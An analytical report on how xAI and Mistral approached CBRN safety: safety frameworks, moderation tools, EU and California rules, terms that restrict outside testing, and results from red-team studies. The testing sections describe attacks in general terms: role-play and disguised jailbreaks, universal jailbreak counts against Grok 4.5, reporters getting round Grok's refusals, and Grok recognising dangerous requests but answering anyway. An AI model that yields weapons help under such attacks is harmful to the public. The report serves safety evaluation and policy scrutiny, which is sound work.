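Ekenstam's posts prompted the quick patch of February 2025, but not the draft framework. An earlier copy of the framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 10 February, about two weeks before he complained. The AI summit in Paris opened that day, which was the deadline for companies to publish such policies. Sixteen companies, including xAI, had agreed to do so in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR.

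The causes of the August 2025 documents are less clear. xAI wrote that it had added the filters because of Grok 4's strong abilities in biology and chemistry. Without safeguards, the version in its consumer app scored 71% on the text questions of the VCT. xAI put biology first because it considers the possible harm greatest there, which doesn't look like a response to a scare about chemical weapons.

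xAI comes closest to acknowledging the events of February in the Grok 4 card, where it concedes that previous generations of Grok showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and says it took measures against this. The passage mentions neither Grok 3 nor chemical weapons, but it fits what Ekenstam and others reported. Their posts may well have helped prompt xAI to address the problem, although a company running its own refusal tests would have found it anyway.

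Criticism in July probably affected the timing more than the content. The Fortune article came out five weeks before the framework, too late to have prompted a project that involved four outside organisations and a new set of test questions. European rules may also have influenced the timing. xAI had agreed at the end of July to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the first EU duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August. The Grok 4 card also mentions customers in the EU.

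The December revision has the clearest cause, which is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on the new version. xAI says the framework complies with the act and quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The additions also follow the act's requirements that large developers explain how they use recognised standards and handle risks from their own internal use of a model.

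California's act leaves developers to set their own thresholds, including the acceptable answer rate. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. From January 2026, the state could therefore hold xAI to its one-in-20 limit, but xAI removed the limit six months later. The act gives developers some reason to publish fewer figures, but no direct evidence shows that this was xAI's motive. The act also requires developers to publish a justification for any material change. The June text gives no reason for dropping the limit, though xAI could have published one elsewhere.

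The EU's influence on the June version is better documented. xAI took its risk categories and much of its vocabulary from the Code of Practice, and the new text took effect about a month before the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Code allows companies to publish a summary, so xAI may have kept the missing figures in a fuller version for regulators.

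The new example about chemical warfare agents comes closer to Ekenstam's complaint than any other passage in the four versions, but it appeared 16 months after his posts. If xAI was reacting to the press at all, LBC's January 2026 test of Grok on the same subject is more likely to have prompted the addition.

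## What safeguards did Mistral build?

xAI put biology and chemistry filters in front of Grok itself, whereas Mistral mostly gave customers the tools to build their own. Before Enkrypt AI's test in May 2025 it offered a moderation API and an optional safety prompt, and developers had to switch on both. Mistral added better tools in 2026, one of which can read images. It does not appear to have retrained the Pixtral models, or to have published the results of a CBRN test for any model up to Mistral Large 4.

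### The tools before May 2025

Mistral released the moderation API in November 2024, six months before Enkrypt AI published its results. Developers send it text, and a classifier built on a small Mistral model returns a score for each of nine categories. According to Mistral's *Moderation*, the category "Dangerous and Criminal Content" covers guidance on creating weapons or explosives, as well as fraud, theft and drug trafficking. There is no separate category for CBRN.

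The API does not block anything. Customers have to write software that submits each message and acts on the scores it gets back. Mistral suggests thresholds, which customers can change. On its internal test set, Mistral reports a precision of 0.8 to 0.9, meaning that 10 to 20% of the flagged texts were harmless. Recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier caught, ranged from 0.7 to 0.99 depending on the category, so customers can't tell from this range whether the classifier misses 1% of weapons requests or 30%.

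It also read only text, a serious gap for a model like Pixtral, because the harmful part of a prompt like Enkrypt AI's could be in the image. The API could also check the model's reply, which would have been more useful.

The safety prompt is older and already appeared in Mistral's documentation in January 2024. Setting the safe_prompt option in a request adds four sentences of general advice to the conversation, such as "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content," but none of them mentions weapons. Mistral reports that with this advice added, its models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts from the community, but it doesn't say how many questions there were or what they covered. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* now tells developers to use a newer tool instead.

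Mistral (2024) explained when it launched the API that it ran the moderation service in Le Chat, so users there did not have to do anything. On the API, the company building the app decided whether to use the service. People who ran downloaded weights could add their own filter but were not required to.

Mistral may also have run some checks on API traffic by default, since its older terms barred users from bypassing its moderation and let cloud customers turn off its filters. Whatever checks were in place, Enkrypt AI still drew many harmful answers from Pixtral-12B on Mistral's own platform that spring.

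### What Mistral added afterwards

In its reply to Enkrypt AI, Mistral addressed child safety but promised no specific fix for weapons content. Mistral's *Changelog*, its public list of product updates, has no entry for Pixtral after November 2024 and no moderation update between May 2025 and March 2026. The list omits version 25.02 of Pixtral-Large, which AWS hosted, so Mistral could have retrained a model without listing it. That seems unlikely for models with a version date in their names, because customers expect a dated version to stay the same.

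Mistral moved Pixtral's functions into other models instead. Mistral Small 4, which Mistral (2026) announced on 16 March, combined Pixtral's image handling with the reasoning and coding skills of two other model families. If Mistral trained the newer models to refuse more, that training did not change Pixtral for people still using it.

On 12 March 2026, ten months after the report, Mistral released a new moderation model and a feature called Custom Guardrails. The new model separates "Dangerous" from "Criminal" content and adds a category for jailbreaks, the change closest to Enkrypt AI's method. However, the published category descriptions no longer mention weapons. Instructions for a chemical weapon should fall under both "Dangerous" and "Criminal", so the classifier may catch them as reliably as before. But customers can no longer confirm from the descriptions that it is meant to catch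 them.

Custom Guardrails removes most of the programming. The customer adds a few lines to a request, or attaches them once to an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks), and Mistral's servers block any message that scores above the threshold. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* notes that these guardrails check only what goes into the model. A harmful answer could therefore get through, as it could with the input filters in xAI's Grok 4 card, unless the Mistral customer also sent it to the moderation API.

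Mistral's example code sets thresholds only for sexual content and self-harm. In the sample error message, the categories the customer did not set have a threshold of 1, which switches a category off. This may just be a careless illustration, because the documentation elsewhere implies that Mistral still evaluates those categories. But a developer who copies the example may be wrong to assume that it covers weapons.

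Mistral did not address images until 4 August 2026, when it released Shieldstral, a small classifier that anyone can download. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), customers write their policy as a yes-or-no question in plain language, and the classifier returns a score for a text, an image or both. A customer could ask whether a message seeks help with a chemical weapon, which is much more specific than "Dangerous". The announcement lists tests of text safety, refusal detection, adaptability to new policies and images, but gives no separate result for CBRN. Shieldstral also requires the most work from customers, who must run it on their own machines, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

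| Tool | Available from | Who switches it on | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | By January 2024 | Customer | General advice to the model; no filter |
| Moderation in Le Chat | By November 2024 | Mistral | Text |
| Moderation API | November 2024 | Customer | Text of questions or answers |
| Custom Guardrails | March 2026 | Customer | Text of questions |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | Customer, on its own hardware | Text and images, in questions or answers |

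The tools can help when customers use them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, rated *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* "Very Good" overall, the second-best of five grades, on a French-language safety test that included indiscriminate weapons. The rating covers all the harms tested and applies to the model and moderation together, so it doesn't show how much the moderation contributed or how well the model did on weapons alone.

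### CBRN testing in the model cards

Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 with open weights on 28 April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* summarises Mistral's card as covering the model's capabilities, access and pricing, and the summary mentions no CBRN evaluation. In the card, Mistral leaves the safety of finished products to the companies that deploy them. NVIDIA's card for the same model, *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, recommends further testing before anyone builds the model into a product, but names no particular danger.

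Mistral has published a 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4, but two news sites that cite it disagree on what it measures. *Mistral Large 4*, from the Austrian site news.at, describes it as the share of malicious requests about cyberattacks that the model refuses. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, describes it as an average over JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, three tests that cover many kinds of harm.

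The 96.6% figure is not a CBRN result on either reading. If it is a rate for cyberattacks, it does not cover chemistry. If it is an average over all three tests, a model could answer every CBRN question and still score 96.6%, as long as those questions made up no more than about 3.4% of the total. Neither site mentions a separate CBRN evaluation.

The red teaming that Mistral described before releasing the weights was also about cybersecurity. For the 6 October preview, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". The authorities may also have asked about chemical or biological weapons, but Mistral did not mention it.

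That arrangement shows that Mistral moderates the ordinary version of Large 4, since otherwise it would have had no moderation to reduce. It has not said whether the moderation covers CBRN content. According to iXBT, Mistral warned that the weights, which it released on 29 October, do not automatically come with the API's protections, and that teams running the model themselves have to supply their own.

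### The EU Code of Practice

Mistral has also made a public commitment on CBRN risk by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline do not get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

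The safety chapter is the one relevant to weapons. In its first commitment, quoted in METR (2025), signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". They must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, the developer has to work out how its model might help someone develop or use CBRN weapons, test for that, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and add safeguards if the model exceeds the limit. It then reports the results to the Commission's AI Office.

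Mistral's safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and retraining designed to remove them, and the company has to take into account how it distributes its models. Open weights make both requirements harder to meet. Companies also have to test in the formats relevant to the risk, so a text-only test would be hard to defend for a model that reads images.

The chapter covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, put the number of companies concerned at 5 to 15 worldwide. Pixtral-12B is almost certainly too small, but the much larger Pixtral-Large could be near the threshold.

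Mistral's papers on Large 4 don't state how the model is classed under the AI Act, according to news.at, but it is probably over the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At a third of that speed, the cluster would pass the threshold in about five weeks, and developers usually train their largest models for longer. If so, Large 4 would not qualify for the Act's relief for open-source models, which excludes models with systemic risk.

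The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory to all three chapters of the code and xAI as a signatory to only the chapter on safety and security. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the EU's rules on transparency and copyright. The two companies have made the same promise on weapons. Mistral's signature doesn't prove that it has a model with systemic risk, because companies without one can voluntarily sign the safety chapter and name the models they want it to cover, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

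The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the act, not the code, but a signatory that ignored its commitments would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including both Pixtral models, into compliance.

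Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework. Like xAI, it promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish one, but Mistral was still missing from METR's list in December 2025. It may have given the AI Office a framework privately, as the code allows. Outsiders could see xAI drop its limit on dangerous answers because xAI's framework was public. Without a public framework from Mistral, they can't tell what level of CBRN risk it considers acceptable.

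### Why Mistral leaves the controls to customers

Mistral justifies this design by arguing that harm depends on context. When it launched the moderation API, it wrote that it wanted users to adapt the tool to their own applications and safety standards. It went further with Shieldstral, arguing that there is "no single 'correct' set of categories" because definitions of safety differ between applications. The same text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. This position is close to a principle of neutrality, in which Mistral supplies the tool and the customer decides what counts as harm. It also fits Mensch's view of defence customers.

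The argument is strong for most of the nine categories in the moderation API. A law firm and a children's game need different rules on legal advice and violence, so a single rule for all customers would be wrong in many cases. The argument is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because hardly any legitimate product needs to help people make them. A crude filter would hurt pharmaceutical companies, which need to discuss toxic substances, but Mistral could keep a narrow filter on the most dangerous steps and let customers set everything else. It already does something similar for cybersecurity by offering vetted partners a version of Large 4 with fewer restrictions than the public version.

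Customers may leave the controls off. Some will not know they exist, and others will want to avoid the extra delay or false alarms. Mistral has published no figures on how many customers use its moderation tools, so it's hard to say how common this is.

A more serious problem is that the person asking for help with a weapon may be the customer. Anyone can open an account and send requests straight to the API, and someone planning an attack will not add a guardrail to his own messages. Filters that customers control protect a business from its users, but only measures that Mistral applies itself can protect the public from a customer. Mistral's business terms allow it to monitor use automatically, and it evidently runs some moderation on Large 4, but it has not shown that either would catch a request about a chemical weapon.

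Mistral can't apply any such measure to downloaded weights. Few individuals could run Large 4 at home, since the examples in its model card use eight graphics processors, but a university or a company could. According to news.at, a company needs a commercial licence from Mistral to offer the model as a service. Mistral could make a CBRN filter a condition of that licence. The filter would then cover people who use the model through another host, while organisations that run it for themselves would keep control of it.

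## What did later outside tests find, and do the terms permit such tests?

Outsiders have kept testing Grok and Mistral's models since the two original reports, mostly in ways the companies' terms forbid without permission. Grok has improved on biology, but in July 2026 it was still the easiest of four leading models to jailbreak. There is less evidence on Mistral. A small Mistral model answered about nine in ten CBRN requests in the spring of 2025, even when testers asked plainly. The newest Mistral model with outside results was still in the riskier group in May 2026.

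### The rules on testing

xAI's policy of January 2025 required its "official blessing" for circumventing safeguards. In the August 2026 version, xAI asks for "official written consent" from anyone outside an official red team. It also lists "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" among the ways users may not harm its service. The policy doesn't explain how to get consent.

The ban on adversarial prompting widens the rule. Someone who asks Grok a plain question about chemical weapons to see whether it refuses has not obviously circumvented anything if Grok answers. But xAI does not define adversarial prompting, and the term could cover any request written in the hope that the model will fail.

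Mistral AI's partner terms of May 2026 forbid "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products, in addition to its older ban on bypassing moderation. Those words come from computer security, so a customer could argue that they don't cover asking a model harmful questions, though "or similar" makes that argument risky. The clause has no exception for testers with consent, although Mistral could presumably agree to one separately.

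Mistral's weapons clause also applies to testers on its own platform, because it forbids generating content related to weapons development for any reason. But a tester breaks the clause only when the test finds a fault and the model produces such content.

Enkrypt AI would struggle to repeat its Pixtral test within these rules. There is no sign that Mistral acted against Enkrypt, or that either company closed an account over any of the tests described here. Even without enforcement, a graduate student or freelance journalist might reasonably decide to test something else, because the partner terms let Mistral suspend a customer for any breach, and its usual cap on liability does not apply to this kind of breach.

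Anyone can download Pixtral-12B and attack it on their own computers for as long as they like, because its Apache licence doesn't restrict testing. Such tests show how well the model's training holds up, but not how well the filters on Mistral's servers work. Researchers can't do this with Grok models that xAI offers only as a service.

Klyman noted in 2024 that some developers of research models avoid acceptable use policies because the restrictions could deter red teaming. He cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with such policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith.

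The case for allowing outside tests without the company's approval is fairly strong. xAI patched Grok within days of outside complaints in February 2025 and again that July, so it has benefited from tests it had not commissioned. A rule that only approved people may test also lets a company exclude its critics.

The main argument against such a promise is that weapons are the worst subject for it. A successful test produces the text that the safeguards exist to withhold, and anyone caught asking could claim to be a researcher. A blanket exemption for CBRN requests would therefore be a bad idea, but a conditional one is easier to defend, for example if testers have to identify themselves, tell the developer first and keep the dangerous text private. Enkrypt AI and the research non-profit FAR.AI, which tested Grok in 2026, already do something close to this. Both gave details to the developers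 and left the full material out of their publications.

### Two informal tests of Grok

A self-described safety tester tried Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July 2025, just after its release. The model helped with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm. The requests were almost plain, and the tester's main point was that Grok 4 didn't require a jailbreak. Nobody had reported whether Ekenstam needed one for Grok 3.

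In the reasoning summaries it shows users, Grok often flagged a request as dangerous or illegal but answered it anyway. It could apparently identify dangerous requests, so it probably lacked training or instructions to decline them.

The evidence has the same weaknesses as Ekenstam's. The tester rightly withheld the full answers, said they were not interested in whether the instructions were correct, and did not report how many attempts they made or how many were refused. The tester also conceded that the nuclear answer was not very usable and had not tried advanced biological questions.

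In an update on 15 July, the tester wrote that xAI had added rudimentary keyword filters that blocked some requests about chemistry, biology and self-harm, but that the approaches from the original test still worked. A day later, after a short talk with a member of xAI's safety staff, the tester had seen no further changes. On 20 August xAI described its filters as "AI-powered". Either it had replaced the July filters by then, or the tester, who could see only which requests were blocked, was wrong about how they worked.

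In LBC's January 2026 test, Grok made some attempt to refuse. Henrys reported that it recognised certain details as restricted and tried to steer the conversation towards safer topics, but LBC's reporters got past this in less than five minutes. They obtained instructions for several toxic agents and information about a biological weapon. They could not get the same from other popular chatbots. Henrys did not specify the other chatbots, the version of Grok or the number of attempts, so the comparison is hard to weigh.

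The specialists LBC asked to assess the material disagreed. Lennie Phillips of the British defence think tank RUSI, who had investigated chemical weapons in Syria for the international body that enforces the ban on them, thought the information took away "the mystery of lab work", widened the pool of people who might use chemical agents and made them less likely to be caught. James Milnes, a former CBRN specialist at the British defence ministry and NATO, argued that most of this knowledge had been public for years and that the main constraints were still intent, access to materials and practical competence.

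The two experts disagree less than it seems, since Phillips was mostly talking about who might try and Milnes about who would succeed. Alexander Ghionis, a researcher at the University of Sussex, made a point that connects their views. Fluent, confident descriptions can make a weapon seem feasible much faster than they make it feasible, so even poor instructions could do harm by encouraging someone to start. The experts who looked at Grok's guidance on one toxin confirmed that it could cause serious harm, including to the person trying to make the toxin, but none of these comments measures uplift.

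The British government called the findings "deeply concerning", raised them with xAI directly and said it expected immediate, robust action. xAI did not answer LBC's questions before publication, but sent an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### Benchmarks that include Grok

The Future of Life Institute's safety index uses scores from HELM, a public set of benchmarks run at Stanford. The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1 on the broadest of these, the lowest score among eight developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93, and the next lowest, DeepSeek's R1, scored 0.48.

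That is weak evidence about weapons. The benchmark covers 314 kinds of risk, most of them unrelated to weapons, and xAI deliberately allows some content that its rivals refuse. A model that refused every harmful CBRN request could still get a low score.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) is more useful because it separates easy tests from hard ones. Grok 4 scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of blunt harmful requests, and 0.40 on HarmBench, a harder set. GPT-5 scored 1.00 and 0.98. All six developers with results scored at least 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, so that kind of test hardly distinguishes between them. Both tests again cover general harms, and neither table includes Mistral.

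*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok on weapons specifically. In the week of 13 July 2026, the FAR.AI team tried the same jailbreaks on four models, using requests in five fields: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and 500 with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

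| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, so an experienced attacker would barely have had to search. The dollar figures are estimates of the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own toolkit, and for the two strongest models they are only lower bounds. A result of zero does not mean that a model is secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more powerful.

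FAR.AI's announcement describes the results less precisely than its report does. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". In the report, however, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one field. In biology, the experts found none that worked reliably on Grok 4.5.

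The biology result is the best outside evidence that xAI's safeguards have improved. The expert-guided attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. In each of the other four fields, including chemistry, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This fits xAI's decision to put biology first. Ekenstam's complaint and most of LBC's findings were about chemistry and toxins, so the progress was mostly outside the areas they had raised.

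xAI's own figures look much better, with its standard jailbreaks drawing disallowed help less than 1% of the time from the model before Grok 4.6. Both results can be true. xAI reports an average over a fixed set of attacks, whereas FAR.AI looked for the ones that worked, and an attacker needs only one of those. As in most such tests, Timm and colleagues measured compliance and not uplift.

### Mistral after the Pixtral report

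Enkrypt AI soon tested another Mistral model, this time in text only. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, its October 2025 study, covers ten models as of the second quarter of that year. The testers wrote 200 CBRN prompts, 50 for each of the four subjects, and added 180 from an outside benchmark. They sent each prompt three times, as a plain request, in disguise, and inside a role-play jailbreak, for a total of 1,140 requests per model.

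Two people rated every answer, and their agreement was high, at 0.87 where 1 is perfect. This was a clear improvement on the Pixtral report.

Mistral Small had the worst results of the ten models. It gave harmful answers to 94% of requests overall, and to between 89% and 96% depending on the form of the attack. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate, 13%.

The range for Mistral Small includes the plain requests, and the model rarely refused even those, which had no image and no disguise. This suggests that images may not be the only reason the Pixtral models failed. Mistral Small is a different model, but it would be odd if Mistral had trained Pixtral to refuse firmly and left Mistral Small rarely refusing during the same months.

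Mistral Small also differed most from its rivals on plain requests, where its failure rate was at least 89% and the median across the ten models was 33.8%. Under the role-play jailbreak the median was 86%, so most of the other models failed nearly as often. Choosing Mistral Small over a typical rival would therefore have made a large difference mainly to someone who didn't know a good jailbreak.

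The study calls for caution, partly because Enkrypt AI had the same commercial interest as before. It tested "mistral-small-latest", a label that points to whichever version is current, so it is unclear exactly which model was tested. The paper also credits the outside benchmark to the wrong people and the wrong year, which suggests carelessness with the text, though not necessarily with the data.

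The press release for the study, reprinted by CIO Influence as *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study*, doesn't match the paper either. A Mistral model came last in both, but the release names a different one, Magistral-Medium, at 84.3%. The release also gives 18.9% as the lowest rate, yet lists Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%. It may describe an earlier round of the same work.

The outside benchmark comes from the data company Scale AI, which doesn't sell protection against these failures as Enkrypt AI does. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts, 180 of them about CBRN weapons and explosives. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained specific dangerous content that isn't easy to find elsewhere. The risk score is the average share of questions answered "yes". It reflects uplift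 more closely than a count of answers would, but it doesn't measure uplift and can't be compared with Enkrypt AI's percentages.

The Mistral model in the FORTRESS paper is Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024. On the CBRN and explosives prompts it compares with other open-weight models as follows:

| Open-weight model | Risk score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.24 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 61.83 |
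| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 61.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 49.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23.33 |

Mistral looks fairly ordinary here among developers that publish weights. Meta's largest model was much safer, so a developer could publish weights without getting a high score.

The FORTRESS results also make Enkrypt AI's claim of 18 to 40 times look weaker. Over all 500 prompts, GPT-4o scored 50.30 and Mixtral 60.41, a modest gap. Part of the reason is that Knight and colleagues developed their prompts against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, but not against Mixtral. This put those companies' models at a disadvantage. Still, GPT-4o resisted almost all of Enkrypt AI's image attacks but did badly on the FORTRESS prompts, so the size of Mistral's deficit depends heavily on the attack.

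Scale AI's public *Fortress* leaderboard uses a larger set of prompts, including private ones that developers cannot train on. Mixtral has a risk score of 56.06 there and GPT-4o 47.18, while the best models now score below 10. Mixtral refuses only 2.77% of harmless requests.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, May 2026), a joint project of Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, covers Mistral Large 3, the most recent Mistral model tested. It tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, 389 of them about CBRN weapons and explosives. Mistral Large 3 was in the group with notably higher risk scores, together with DeepSeek V3.2 and several Korean models. The Claude models scored lowest, and GPT-5.2 was among those in between.

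Mistral Large 3 also had the largest difference between languages. Its risk score under jailbreaks fell by 28 points when the testers switched from English to Korean, about one and a half times the next-largest drop. Lee and colleagues suggest that translation made the jailbreaks less effective, since the testers had refined them in English, so the drop probably doesn't reflect stronger safeguards in Korean. When the testers asked directly, without jailbreaks, the five open-weight models from outside Korea, including Mistral's, complied more often in Korean than in English, by an average of six points.

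Direct requests succeeded 9.6% of the time on average across the 14 models, far below Enkrypt AI's median of 33.8%. However, the tasks also covered fraud, political violence and leaked information, and the models were newer. The rate for any one model, including Mistral's, could be much higher than this average.

### The newest models

None of these tests scored recent models from both companies, so they don't show whether Grok or Mistral is safer. The closest comparison on plain requests is between Grok 4's score of 0.92 on blunt harmful requests and Mistral Small's failure on at least 89% of CBRN requests. That still compares general harms with weapons, and the July 2025 tester got weapons answers from Grok 4 with almost plain requests.

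The results also don't cover the current models. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, a month after FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5. LatchBio has tested Grok 4.6 on disguised biology requests, but xAI itself published those results. FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as developers release them.

No outsider appears to have published a CBRN test of Mistral Medium 3.5 or Mistral Large 4, which is unsurprising for Large 4 because Mistral released its weights only on 29 October. Researchers with enough hardware can now test that model's refusals on their own machines, where Mistral's partner terms and its ban on bypassing moderation do not apply. Any moderation on Mistral's own servers will be harder to test, because the customers best placed to try have agreed not to bypass it.
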